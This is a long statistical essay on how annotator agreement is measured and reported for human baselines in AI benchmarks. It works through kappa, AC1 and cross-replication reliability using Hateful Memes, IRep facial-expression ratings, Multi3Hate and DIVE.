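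Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and the paper doesn't explain how the team applied it to three or five. They may have averaged it over pairs of annotators, or used Fleiss' kappa and called it Cohen's. It is also unclear whether "not sure" counted as a third label, and whether the reported kappa covers all the memes that annotators rated or only those that entered the benchmark. Which memes it covers could matter a good deal, because discarding disputed memes raises agreement among the rest.

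The human accuracy raises a similar problem. Separate annotators labelled ten batches, and Kiela and colleagues report accuracy between 83% and 87% for every batch, which they call low variance. They don't give the batch size. If the test set was split into these ten batches, each held 100 memes, and the standard error for one batch was √(0.847 × 0.153 / 100), or 3.6 points. Even if the annotators were equally skilled, all ten batches would score between 83% and 87% less than 1% of the time. The narrow range is much easier to explain if the batches were larger, for instance if ten people each labelled the whole test set.

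### Moderate or substantial?

Kiela and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.684 as "moderate" agreement, which is correct on the scale they cite, from a 2012 article by Mary McHugh. It would be "substantial" on the scale by Landis and Koch.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects several other scales for interpreting agreement, and they differ on a value of 0.684. Banerjee and colleagues (1999) would have called it fair to good, while Popping (1988) considered kappa reliable only above 0.8. Krippendorff's rule for alpha would allow tentative conclusions at 0.684, though he later wrote that even 0.8 was a bare minimum. Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. They advise researchers to justify the one they use and to compare their value with those from similar tasks.

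So the adjective a paper uses for its kappa mostly reflects which article its authors cited. A fixed threshold also has a deeper problem, because the same two annotators' kappa can fall above or below it depending on the mix of items they receive.

### How rare categories lower kappa

Suppose two annotators are each right with probability a, on hateful and harmless memes alike, and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

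Pₒ = a² + (1 − a)²

The share of hateful memes, π, does not appear in this formula, but it does affect chance agreement. Each annotator marks a share q of the memes as hateful, where

q = πa + (1 − π)(1 − a)

Pₑ = q² + (1 − q)²

Putting both into the formula for kappa and simplifying gives

κ = π(1 − π)(2a − 1)² / (q(1 − q))

When half of the memes are hateful, q is also one half and kappa is (2a − 1)². Two annotators who are each right 91.35% of the time then have a kappa of 0.684, the value in the paper. The table shows how kappa changes for the same two annotators as hateful memes become rarer.

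| Share of hateful memes | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | If one annotator marks a meme as hateful, how often the other does too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 50% | 0.68 | 84% |
| 20% | 84% | 62% | 0.58 | 69% |
| 5% | 84% | 78% | 0.29 | 38% |
| 1% | 84% | 83% | 0.08 | 17% |

The annotators are equally accurate in the first and last rows, but their agreement falls from "substantial" to "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale.

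For example, in a set of 1,000 memes, of which 50 are hateful, each annotator would correctly mark about 46 of the 50 as hateful but also wrongly mark about 82 of the 950 harmless ones. Each would mark 128 memes in total, and the two annotators would have only about 49 of them in common.

The kappa of Hateful Memes therefore shouldn't be applied to moderation on a real platform, where hateful posts are presumably a small minority. The calculation probably exaggerates the drop in kappa, because it assumes the same error rate in both settings. Most harmless posts on a platform are easy to recognise, while many of the harmless memes in this benchmark were made to be confusing.

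### High agreement with a kappa near zero

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in real data. The study used a language model to find and summarise Reddit posts about harm from AI, and two researchers checked samples of the model's work. They agreed on whether a summary included the main harm in the post for 93 of 100 summaries, but kappa was 0.19. They agreed less often on whether posts were about harm from AI at all, on 90 of 100, yet kappa was 0.783. Nearly all of the summaries included the main harm, whereas about a third of the posts in the second task were about harm from AI, so both answers were common.

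In another check, with only 14 items, the two researchers agreed on 12 and kappa was exactly zero. Kappa is always zero when one annotator gives every item the same label, because observed agreement and chance agreement then both equal the share of items the other annotator gave that label.

Rowe and colleagues attribute the low values to the rarity of one answer and also report AC1, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, this is

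Pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average share of items to which the annotators give one of the labels. When one label is rare, this term approaches zero and AC1 approaches observed agreement. For the 100 summaries AC1 is 0.923.

Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*, outline the dispute behind the two coefficients. Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the labels, as if annotators had assigned them all at random. Kraemer and colleagues replied in 2002 that high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the items hardly differ. On their view, a low kappa in such a sample is informative because the annotators have not shown that they can tell the items apart.

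The summaries support the reply. Only one table of 100 items gives both 93% agreement and a kappa of 0.19. In that table, both researchers call 92 summaries complete. One researcher calls 3 incomplete and the other calls 6 incomplete, but they agree on only one of these. They therefore disagree on seven of the eight summaries that at least one of them called incomplete.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Rowe and colleagues wanted to know how often the summaries are complete, and over 90% are, whichever researcher is right. If they had wanted a benchmark for detecting incomplete summaries, these labels would have been nearly useless, and the AC1 of 0.923 would not have shown this.

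AC1 can be high even when annotators don't look at the items. Suppose two people each mark a random 5% of memes as hateful. They agree on 90.5% of the memes by chance. Kappa is 0, and AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.90. For the more diligent annotators in the table above, AC1 rises from 0.68 to 0.81 as hateful memes become rarer, although the memes they mark as hateful overlap less and less. AC1 behaves much like observed agreement, so it doesn't solve the problem of rare categories.

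A related coefficient for ordered ratings, AC2, has the same weakness. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had two tax lawyers rate a language model's summaries of Italian court rulings from 1 to 5. Nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5. On one question the lawyers gave the same rating in only 64% of cases, but AC2 was 0.93, because it treats a 4 and a 5 as almost the same and the lawyers rarely used anything else. Piccioli and colleagues put the kappa values in an appendix and prefer AC2 because, as they rightly note, kappa is unstable when most ratings are identical. On the question where both lawyers gave a 5 every time, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

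A full table of which labels each annotator chose is the most useful thing a paper can print. If there is no room for it, agreement calculated separately for each label is a good substitute. This is twice the number of items to which both researchers gave the label, divided by the total number of times they used it. In the study by Rowe and colleagues, it would be 96% for "complete" and 22% for "incomplete".

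### Does the kappa fit the human accuracy?

The test set of Hateful Memes is balanced, so if annotators' errors are independent, an accuracy of 84.7% implies a kappa of (2 × 0.847 − 1)² = 0.48. The paper's figure of 0.684 is much higher. Different error rates for hateful and harmless memes can't explain the gap, because kappa would rise only to 0.53 even if the annotators made all of their mistakes on hateful memes.

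One possible explanation is that annotators tend to make the same mistakes. With two labels, whenever two annotators disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If each is right on 84.7% of the memes and they agree on 84.2%, both must be wrong on 7.4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 2.3%. About half of each annotator's errors would then be shared with the other annotator, either because both made the same mistake or because the gold label is wrong.

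The two figures may also come from different samples. Different people produced them, and the first group rated the memes before the team added the harmless variants, which are probably among the hardest to judge. If the kappa excludes the memes that the team discarded, that would have raised it further. The paper doesn't show which explanation is right, so treating 0.684 as the reliability of the test set is an assumption.

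### Agreement after discussion

A kappa also depends on when a team measures it. In *MOMENTA*, Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021) labelled about 3,500 memes on COVID-19 and another 3,500 on US politics as very harmful, partially harmful or harmless. Their 15 annotators were all linguists or specialists in language processing. They read the guidelines, attended several discussion sessions and then labelled 100 memes from each set. The average kappa across pairs of annotators was 0.241 on COVID-19 and 0.271 on politics.

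The annotators then discussed their disagreements and labelled the same memes again, and kappa rose to 0.704 and 0.711. The increase was similar on a second task, identifying whom a meme targets.

| | Before discussion | After discussion, same memes | Full data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19: how harmful | 0.241 | 0.704 | 0.683 |
| COVID-19: target | 0.317 | 0.815 | 0.782 |
| US politics: how harmful | 0.271 | 0.711 | 0.675 |
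| US politics: target | 0.325 | 0.826 | 0.790 |

The second column means little by itself, because people who have just argued about a meme will remember what they settled on. The third column is better evidence that the discussion taught the annotators something general, because nearly all of the memes in the full data set were new to them and agreement was almost as high.

The discussion may have cleared up misunderstandings of the guidelines, or it may have produced local conventions, for example that jokes about a politician's age are only "partially harmful", which another group could have settled the other way. Kappa rises by the same amount in both cases. Klie and colleagues call an annotation process reproducible if different annotators reach the same results from the same written documentation. By that standard, the value from before the discussion is more relevant, since another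 laboratory would have the guidelines but not the conversation. Repeating the process with new annotators would show how much of the later agreement carries over. The next section covers a study that tried this in three cities.

The Hateful Memes annotators had training and three rounds of feedback before their ratings counted. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement. This is a good reason to train annotators, but it also means the benchmark's kappa partly reflects their training.

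### What happened when another team relabelled the memes

In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025) merged Hateful Memes with four other collections into MemeMind, a set of 43,223 memes, and relabelled them all under one definition of harm. GPT-4o drafted a label and an explanation for each meme, and two other models checked the draft. The models agreed on 88.6% of the memes. Human experts reviewed these and corrected 16% of them, then labelled the rest from scratch. The share of original labels that changed varied widely between the sources.

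| Source | Subject | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | Harmful memes about COVID-19 | 36.5% |
| Hateful Memes | Hate speech | 36.2% |
| MAMI | Misogyny | 25.3% |
| MET | Metaphor in memes | 7.5% |
| ToxiCN-MM | Harmful Chinese memes | 2.3% |

HarMeme is an earlier version of Pramanick and colleagues' COVID-19 set, so the two sources with the most changes are the two whose kappas this section has discussed.

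Gu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the definitions, and the two papers support this explanation, so these percentages are not error rates. MemeMind counts insults to individuals as offensive and crude sexual jokes as vulgar, and it labels memes of either kind harmful. Under the rules for Hateful Memes, neither is hate speech unless it attacks people for a protected characteristic. Some of the changes may also come from GPT-4o, because reviewers who start from a draft tend to accept it.

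Even so, the comparison shows how little a kappa within one team reveals about agreement with outsiders. The annotators of Hateful Memes had a kappa of 0.684. Five annotators who labelled 1,000 MemeMind memes had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. But the old and new labels for Hateful Memes match on only 64% of the memes, which would be a kappa of about 0.28 if both sets of labels were evenly split. (Gu and colleagues describe their 0.81 as "almost perfect", although its confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 0.83 and so begins in the "substantial" range.)

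The choice of definition also affects model scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without any training on MemeMind, scored 77.9%. Of the memes it called harmful, 87% were also labelled harmful in MemeMind, but it found only 57% of the memes that MemeMind labels as harmful. A far smaller model's score rose from 71.9% to 87.4% after training on MemeMind's labels and explanations. Some of that gain may come from understanding memes better, but much of it probably comes from learning which memes this team considers harmful, just as models trained on VQA learned how its workers phrase their answers.

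### How other papers report agreement

The gaps in the Hateful Memes paper are common. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text data sets. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the data, and about half of these reported some measure of agreement. In 52% of cases, the paper gave the value without interpreting it. In 27%, the paper added an adjective of its own, and some papers called values below 0.3 "reasonable". Only 16% cited a published scale, and 5% compared their value with earlier work.

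Klie and colleagues also found papers that used Cohen's kappa with more than two labels per item and papers that reported kappa as a percentage, which readers can mistake for observed agreement. Kiela and colleagues do both, and print their kappa as 68.4.

Only 18% of the papers with human annotation checked their final labels directly to estimate what share was wrong, and the typical check covered 200 items. A small check can underestimate the error rate. For one data set about relations between people and organisations, its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%, but another team later inspected every item and found a rate of 23.9%. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items.

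Their audit covers only text data and only papers from leading venues, so practice elsewhere is probably worse. The first author labelled all the publications himself, going through them several times, so there is no score for agreement between annotators on those labels.

### Noise in the items that annotators agree on

Many teams respond to disagreement by keeping only the items on which annotators agree. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman show in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009) that this can leave more noise than a high kappa suggests. In their model, items are either easy, so that every annotator gives the same label, or hard, so that each annotator flips a coin. Some coin flips match by chance, so some hard items remain among the agreed ones.

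Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items, use both labels equally often and agree on 900, which gives a kappa of 0.8. The 100 disagreements must all be hard items. Two annotators who guess at random on hard items will agree on about half of them, so probably about 100 of the 900 agreed items, or 11%, are hard too. Allowing for random variation, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate with 95% confidence that this share is at most 13.8%. For that limit to be 5%, the annotators could disagree on only 33 of the 1,000 items, a kappa of 0.93.

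Adding annotators helps much more than raising kappa, because five coin flips all match only one time in sixteen. If five annotators agree unanimously on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa is likely to be about 0.64, below the 0.67 that many researchers require. Yet, with the same confidence, at most 5% of those 660 items are hard. A project can therefore miss that threshold and still produce cleaner test data than one that meets it.

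The noise affects comparisons between models. If 125 of 900 test items are coin flips, two equally good models can differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points, through luck alone. The annotation model is a simplification, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge, because real items have more than two levels of difficulty and people also make mistakes on easy ones.

The model still fits Hateful Memes surprisingly well. With balanced labels, kappa in this model is roughly the share of easy items. A kappa of 0.684 would mean that about 68% of the memes are clear to everyone and that people guess at random on the other 32%. A person taking the test would get all of the first group right and half of the second, for a score of 84.2%. The actual human accuracy was 84.7%. So the kappa and the accuracy may be consistent after all, without any shared bias among annotators, if the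 errors cluster on about a third of the memes that are hard for everybody. Two numbers can't prove this, because other mixtures of difficulty and shared bias would fit them too.

If the model is roughly right, the number of ratings per meme matters, and that number is unclear. With three ratings, about 10% of the memes with a unanimous label would be hard ones on which the annotators agreed by chance, compared with about 3% with five ratings. An expert then checked the whole test set and should have caught some of the wrong labels, but on a meme that divides trained annotators evenly, the expert's opinion may be worth little more than one additional rating.

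## Facial expressions rated in three cities

Annotators can agree well with each other and poorly with outsiders, as the relabelling of Hateful Memes suggests. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) measured both kinds of agreement on one task. Crowdworkers in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest separately judged facial expressions in short videos, and their judgements, about four million in total, make up the International Replication (IRep) dataset.

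Raters watched a video and ticked every expression they saw from a list of 30, which included love, awe and contemplation, or ticked "unsure". Each of the 31 boxes counts as a judgement whether or not the rater ticked it, so the four million judgements come from 127,078 viewings of 38,499 videos. At most two people in each city rated a given video. Raters earned an average of $12 an hour in Mexico City, $14 in Kuala Lumpur and $20 in Budapest.

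The platform and the form were the same everywhere, so Wong and colleagues attribute differences in agreement between the cities to the raters. This is mostly reasonable, but raters in the three cities did not rate exactly the same videos. The cities' totals of 22,955, 13,422 and 27,666 videos add up to 64,043, so at least a third of the 38,499 videos were rated in only one city. Wong and colleagues don't explain whether the figures for each city leave out these videos. The released data also don't identify individual raters, so nobody can check whether a few people gave most of the ratings in one city.

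### How cross-kappa works

Wong and colleagues calculate Cohen's kappa separately for each expression within each city. They then introduce cross-kappa, written κₓ, which compares raters from different cities. For sadness in Mexico City and Budapest, the calculation has three steps:

1. Pair each Mexico City rating with each Budapest rating of the same video, which gives four pairs if both cities supplied two raters. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the share of pairs in which one rater ticked "sadness" and the other did not.
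2. Pair every Mexico City rating with every Budapest rating, whichever videos they belong to. The share of these pairs that disagree is the expected disagreement, Dₑ.
3. Calculate κₓ = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Suppose raters in one city tick "sadness" on 10% of viewings and raters in another on 20%. Random pairs with one rater from each city then disagree 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of the time. If pairs that saw the same video disagree only 13% of the time, cross-kappa is 1 − 0.13/0.26 = 0.5. With a single rating per video in each city, the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa.

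Cross-kappa is low whenever the raters in either city are inconsistent, even if the two cities see faces in the same way on average. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide it by the square root of the product of the two within-city kappas:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(κ_A × κ_B)

For awe, kappa is 0.1208 in Mexico City and 0.1170 in Budapest, and cross-kappa is 0.0817. The normalised value is

0.0817 / √(0.1208 × 0.1170) = 0.0817 / 0.1189 ≈ 0.69

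The normalised figure suggests that the two cities have fairly similar views about awe, and that the raw figure is low mostly because of noise, which is just as common within each city.

The division follows a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. The result approximates the correlation that the two cities' average ratings would have if each video had enough raters for individual errors to cancel out.

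When a within-city kappa is close to zero, small errors in it have a large effect on the normalised value. Kappa for shame in Mexico City is 0.02, and the normalised value with Kuala Lumpur is 2.31, although a true correlation can't exceed 1. Seven of the 93 normalised values in the paper are above 1. Contemplation has a high normalised value of 0.90 between Mexico City and Budapest, but this comes from a cross-kappa of 0.07 and within-city kappas of 0.05 and 0.12. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures and leaves them to future work.

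### Four combinations of agreement

Agreement within cities and agreement between cities can each be high or low. Wong and colleagues give examples of three of the four combinations.

| Within cities | Between cities | Example | Within-city kappas | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| High | Low | Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
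| Low | Low | Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Low | High | None in the paper | – | – | – |

Raters agree about sadness and love almost as much across cities as within them. A benchmark could take its gold labels for these expressions from any of the three cities without greatly disadvantaging people from the other two.

Contentment is the most troubling case for a benchmark. Raters in Mexico City agree with each other on which videos show it, as do raters in Kuala Lumpur, but the two groups choose different videos. Careful people from one city would score no better than chance against the other city's labels. Adding raters would make each city's gold label more stable but would not bring the two cities' labels closer together.

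Kuala Lumpur is the exception on contentment, where the normalised value between Mexico City and Budapest is 0.85. Kuala Lumpur also differs from both cities on contemplation (0.75 within the city, 0.04 with each of the others) and on "neutral". All three words suit a calm face, so raters in Kuala Lumpur may have used a different word for the same look.

Other research makes this plausible. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate and rate expressions from 4,659 photographs. They found 28 kinds of expression with a reliable meaning in at least one country, 21 of which had much the same meaning in all six. But expressions that people called "contemplation" in some countries were "doubt" in others, and "satisfaction" and "contentment" traded places in the same way.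 Brooks and colleagues couldn't separate differences in perception from imperfect translation. (Their study is not fully independent of IRep, because Alan Cowen worked on both.)

Some psychologists see larger differences between cultures. The review *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* cites evidence that people in East Asian cultures often recognise standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than people in Western cultures.

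A benchmark designer can accept either answer when raters see the same expression but use different words for it. If they see the faces differently, the benchmark needs a separate gold label for each population or has to drop the expression.

Awe is hard to judge in all three cities, but averaging ratings would help. A single rater's reliability is 0.12, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.8 for the average of about 30 raters. Low agreement both within and between cities is a reason for benchmark designers to collect many more ratings per item or to define the label more clearly.

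The remaining combination, low agreement within cities and high agreement between them, can't occur if both pools are inconsistent. In theory the normalised value is at most 1, so cross-kappa can't exceed √(κ_A × κ_B). But if only one pool is inconsistent, its members can agree more with outsiders than with each other. For example, kappa might be 0.64 in a careful city, while in a careless city half of the ratings are random and the rest are as good as the careful city's. Two ratings from the careless city are both non-random only a quarter of the time, so kappa there would be 0.16. If one rating comes from each city, both are non-random half the time, so cross-kappa would be 0.32.

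In IRep, raters in Mexico City agreed more with raters in Kuala Lumpur than with each other on 20 of the 31 labels, a pattern Wong and colleagues don't discuss. For pride, kappa was 0.05 within Mexico City and 0.22 between the two cities. Kuala Lumpur had the highest within-city kappa on all 31 labels, so its raters were probably more careful or better practised. Pay in dollars doesn't explain this, because Budapest's raters earned the most. A benchmark team that finds this pattern should look for a problem with its annotators before concluding that the task is at fault.

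### The dispute over a threshold of 0.6

Many researchers treat a kappa of 0.6 as the minimum for usable data, a threshold that Wong and colleagues trace to the Landis and Koch scale. In 1996, Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* urged researchers on language and dialogue to adopt kappa, partly because the measures that different teams reported could not be compared. The threshold still appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable.

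Wong and colleagues argue that such a threshold suits an older practice, in which two graduate students with detailed guidelines labelled a balanced set of items. Crowdworkers vary more in culture and training, and they often judge subjective questions or rare categories, both of which lower kappa, as the previous section showed. Kappa is typically 0.2 to 0.4 for the toxicity of online comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for users' preferences between two versions of a product. If even the best obtainable labels fall below the threshold, a team can't use it to tell good work from bad.

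They also blame the threshold for a decline in reporting. Some of the most cited datasets in AI, including the image collection ImageNet, have no published agreement score. Researchers who expect a score below 0.6 have a reason to omit it or to report plain percentage agreement instead.

The IRep figures support a stronger case against the 0.6 threshold than Wong and colleagues make. No label reaches 0.6 in Mexico City or Budapest, but twelve do in Kuala Lumpur. The threshold would therefore accept Kuala Lumpur's ratings of contemplation and contentment, which don't agree with those from either of the other cities. It would also reject Mexico City's ratings of love, which narrowly miss at 0.597, even though they agree with those from both other cities.

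Stricter thresholds can exclude all of a study's data. In *Better Than Their Reputation?* (2012), students judged whether search results were relevant, and requiring a minimum agreement of 0.8 would have removed all their assessments. Even a minimum kappa of 0.4 removed 17 of the 30 sets. A threshold for single raters can also exclude reliable pooled labels, as it would in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), where alpha is 0.571 but the panel averages have a reliability of 0.802.

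The counter-argument is that careless data passes without a threshold. A team with a kappa of 0.2 can always call its task subjective, and readers usually can't check. A low score is much harder to explain away if the team fixed a minimum in advance. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) planned to require a weighted kappa of 0.60 between its author's grades and an AI judge's, but the result was 0.23. Most answers scored near the top of the scale, which partly excuses the result, but the paper still reported a failed check and a material limitation.

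Normalised cross-kappa doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it removes the noise that careless raters add. In the invented example above, it equals 0.32 / √(0.64 × 0.16) = 1, a perfect score, even though half of the ratings in one pool are random.

Wong and colleagues avoid this by using several numbers together. They propose having a trusted group, such as experts or the researchers themselves, relabel a random part of the data. The crowd passes if its internal agreement is close to the trusted group's and the normalised value is close to 1. A crowd with an agreement of 0.16 fails if the experts reach 0.64, but if the experts also reach only 0.16, the problem is probably the task. A crowd that agrees far more than the experts is also suspicious, because its members may have copied from each other or followed guidelines that oversimplify the question.

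This comparison is a better test than a fixed threshold of 0.6, though it costs more and assumes that the trusted group is reliable. It addresses the worry about careless data only if teams run it, because a team that drops the threshold without repeating any of the labelling has removed a check.

### Repeating the work

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, turn the idea of replication into a general procedure. It begins with three measurements on a single round of labelling:

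- **Agreement:** Krippendorff's alpha among the raters.
- **Variability:** how widely the answers to each item spread, which shows whether disagreement is general or comes from a few items.
- **Number of raters:** the team draws random subsets of raters, 100 times for each subset size, and looks for the smallest size at which alpha barely changes from draw to draw.

The team then repeats the labelling at another time or with other people, and makes two comparisons:

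- **Stability:** how strongly the combined labels from the two rounds correlate.
- **Similarity of the pools:** cross-replication reliability, the general name for measures such as cross-kappa, which should be close to the agreement within each round.

Inel and colleagues recommend that teams do this as a pilot before paying for the full dataset, and publish the results as a scorecard. They tried the procedure on nine datasets that researchers had already labelled three to five times.

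Using the measures together can justify keeping a dataset that a threshold on agreement alone would reject. In five of the nine datasets, crowdworkers chose which concepts were relevant to a news video. Alpha was only 0.25 to 0.44, but the combined labels from different rounds correlated at 0.85 or more. Raters disagreed in the same way each time, so the average label was stable. Repeating the ratings also revealed outdated labels. About 20 years after people first rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words, new raters gave much lower scores to "Maradona" and "football" and to "Arafat" and "peace".

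For IRep, Inel and colleagues analysed a further repetition with raters from various countries. They measured agreement on the whole set of expressions that each rater ticked, with partial credit for overlapping sets. Agreement was 0.13 in the international pool, compared with 0.23, 0.25 and 0.50 in the three cities. They list the 0.50 under Budapest, but their Budapest figures for single expressions resemble the earlier paper's figures for Kuala Lumpur, so they seem to have mixed up the city names. In their table, the international pool had the lowest agreement on 19 of the 30 expressions, although they write that it had the lowest on almost all of them.

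They conclude that the disagreement comes from the raters' diverse backgrounds, and recommend separate pools of people with similar characteristics. The evidence for this is weak. According to the dataset's description, reproduced on Gitstar Ranking's *replication dataset* page, the international round is not a strict replication because it used a different platform and slightly different answer options.

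The drop also looks too large for diversity alone to explain. In a pool with equal numbers from the three cities, two random raters would come from the same city a third of the time. For sadness, the average kappa is 0.56 within cities and 0.49 between them, so the mixed pool would have a kappa of roughly 0.56 / 3 + 2 × 0.49 / 3 = 0.51. The international pool had a kappa of 0.22. Its raters may have come from places that differ more than these three cities do, but less careful work on the other platform would explain the figure just as well.

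IRep is the only one of the nine datasets whose annotator pools came from substantially different populations. It is also the only one that Inel and colleagues score as low on both stability and similarity. The news-video rounds even allowed the same people to return. Repeating a task on the same platform is a good way to check whether a result was due to chance, but it shows little about how people elsewhere would answer.

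### What a single pool hides

Most human baselines come from one annotator pool, such as a university's students or one platform's workers. If the gold labels come from the same pool, as on VQA, the human score partly measures shared conventions. Even careful annotators can score low against labels from another pool. For contentment, a researcher with raters only from Kuala Lumpur would report good agreement and high human accuracy. If the same raters were scored against gold labels from Mexico City, the researcher might conclude that people can't recognise contentment.

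Confidence intervals don't warn readers about this. Wong and colleagues point out that standard errors and bootstrapping assume a fixed population of raters. The formula for the standard error of a human score, which the first section gave, needs another term for the choice of pool:

(variance between pools) / (number of pools)

If cities' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, a study in one city can estimate the average for people in general only to within about 5 points, however many residents it tests. Researchers can't estimate this variation from a single pool of participants, so papers leave it out of their uncertainty estimates.

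A model's score can depend heavily on which country's annotators supplied the labels. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) had people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China label the same 300 memes, translated into their languages, as hateful or not. At least five people per country rated each meme, and the majority vote became that country's label. Agreement within each country, measured by alpha, was between 0.39 and 0.47. The best model matched 75.8% of the American labels but only 63.1% of the Indian ones. The American labels also matched only 67% of the Indian ones, so the gap may partly reflect disagreement between the two countries' annotators.

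Nationality explains only part of the disagreement. The majority answers of two groups of five raters, drawn at random from all the countries, matched on 79% of the memes on average, compared with 74% for pairs of countries. So even without national differences, majorities of five would disagree on about a fifth of the memes. Nationality adds 5 percentage points of disagreement on average, and 12 for the United States and India. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both of these countries to explain the disagreements. About 85% of the explanations were cultural, such as different social norms, and 5% concerned language errors.

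People from the same region don't always share a distinct view. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divide agreement within a group by agreement between the group and everyone else. They then shuffle the raters' group memberships many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a ratio. In one of their datasets, more than 4,000 people from eight regions rated how offensive social media comments were. The ratio was 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, but 1.00 for the Chinese-speaking and neighbouring countries that the study groups as the "Sinosphere", where raters agreed with each other no more than with outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet distinguish disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by poor training.

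Keeping only the items on which annotators agree doesn't remove local conventions. *VideoNorms* (2025), a benchmark of social norms in American and Chinese television, tests models on clips where three annotators from the relevant culture agreed, or where four of five did after a split. This is sensible for a benchmark about a particular culture's norms, but on a general test of emotion recognition, the same filter would keep the contentment ratings from Kuala Lumpur, because the raters there agree with one another.

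Comparing one pool per country also can't prove that a difference is cultural. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a benchmark of emotional reactions in several languages, attributes differences in emotion frequency to cultural norms. Its Swahili subset, for example, has 88 "contentment" labels, compared with an average of 112. But the habits of one group of annotators could produce the same gap. The unusual labels from Kuala Lumpur in IRep could also come from one group of workers and how they learned the task. A second, separately recruited pool in Kuala Lumpur would help to show whether they do.

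A benchmark team with a limited budget can learn a lot by giving a few hundred of its items to a second pool of annotators. If both pools score about the same against the gold labels, that is some evidence that the human baseline holds beyond the people who produced it. If they don't, the paper should name each pool and report its score separately, because an average wouldn't describe either pool accurately.

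## Annotator demographics and shared bias in judgements of images

IRep grouped its raters by city. DIVE, a Google dataset in which raters judge how harmful AI-generated images are, groups its raters by gender, age and ethnicity. Comparing groups can reveal a bias that one group has and another lacks, but neither the comparison nor any agreement score can reveal a bias that all annotators share.

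### How DIVE chose its raters and images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, combined two genders, three age bands (18–27, 28–43, and 44 or over) and five ethnic categories into 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each group through Prolific. Each person saw about 50 of the 1,000 images with the prompts that produced them. They rated each image twice from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. After quality checks, 637 people and 31,980 ratings remained, or roughly one rating per image from each group. Raters earned $22.50 for a session that averaged 37 minutes.

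The groups are about equal in size, so a comparison of Black and White raters has the same mix of ages and genders on both sides. But all the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had at least a technical or community college education. The ethnic categories are also broad. "East Asian" includes people from the Middle East, and "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians.

DIVE's images come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image, as had the person who submitted it. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images on which these six people disagreed. Images that all six called unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but only 5.5% of DIVE. This selection probably lowered the reliability of DIVE's ratings, which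 is 0.24, so the figure isn't typical of harm judgements in general.

The selection also affects the paper's conclusion that the trained raters missed many biased images that DIVE's raters considered harmful. By majority vote, the trained raters had called about 53% of the original images unsafe, but only 24% of those in DIVE, so the comparison uses images that make them look unusually lenient.

### Differences between groups

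| Raters | Average harm to themselves | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 or over | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Rastogi and colleagues also express the gaps as probabilities, where 0.5 means no difference. When raters scored harm to themselves, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. The figure was 0.55 for women against men and 0.503 for the youngest raters against the oldest.

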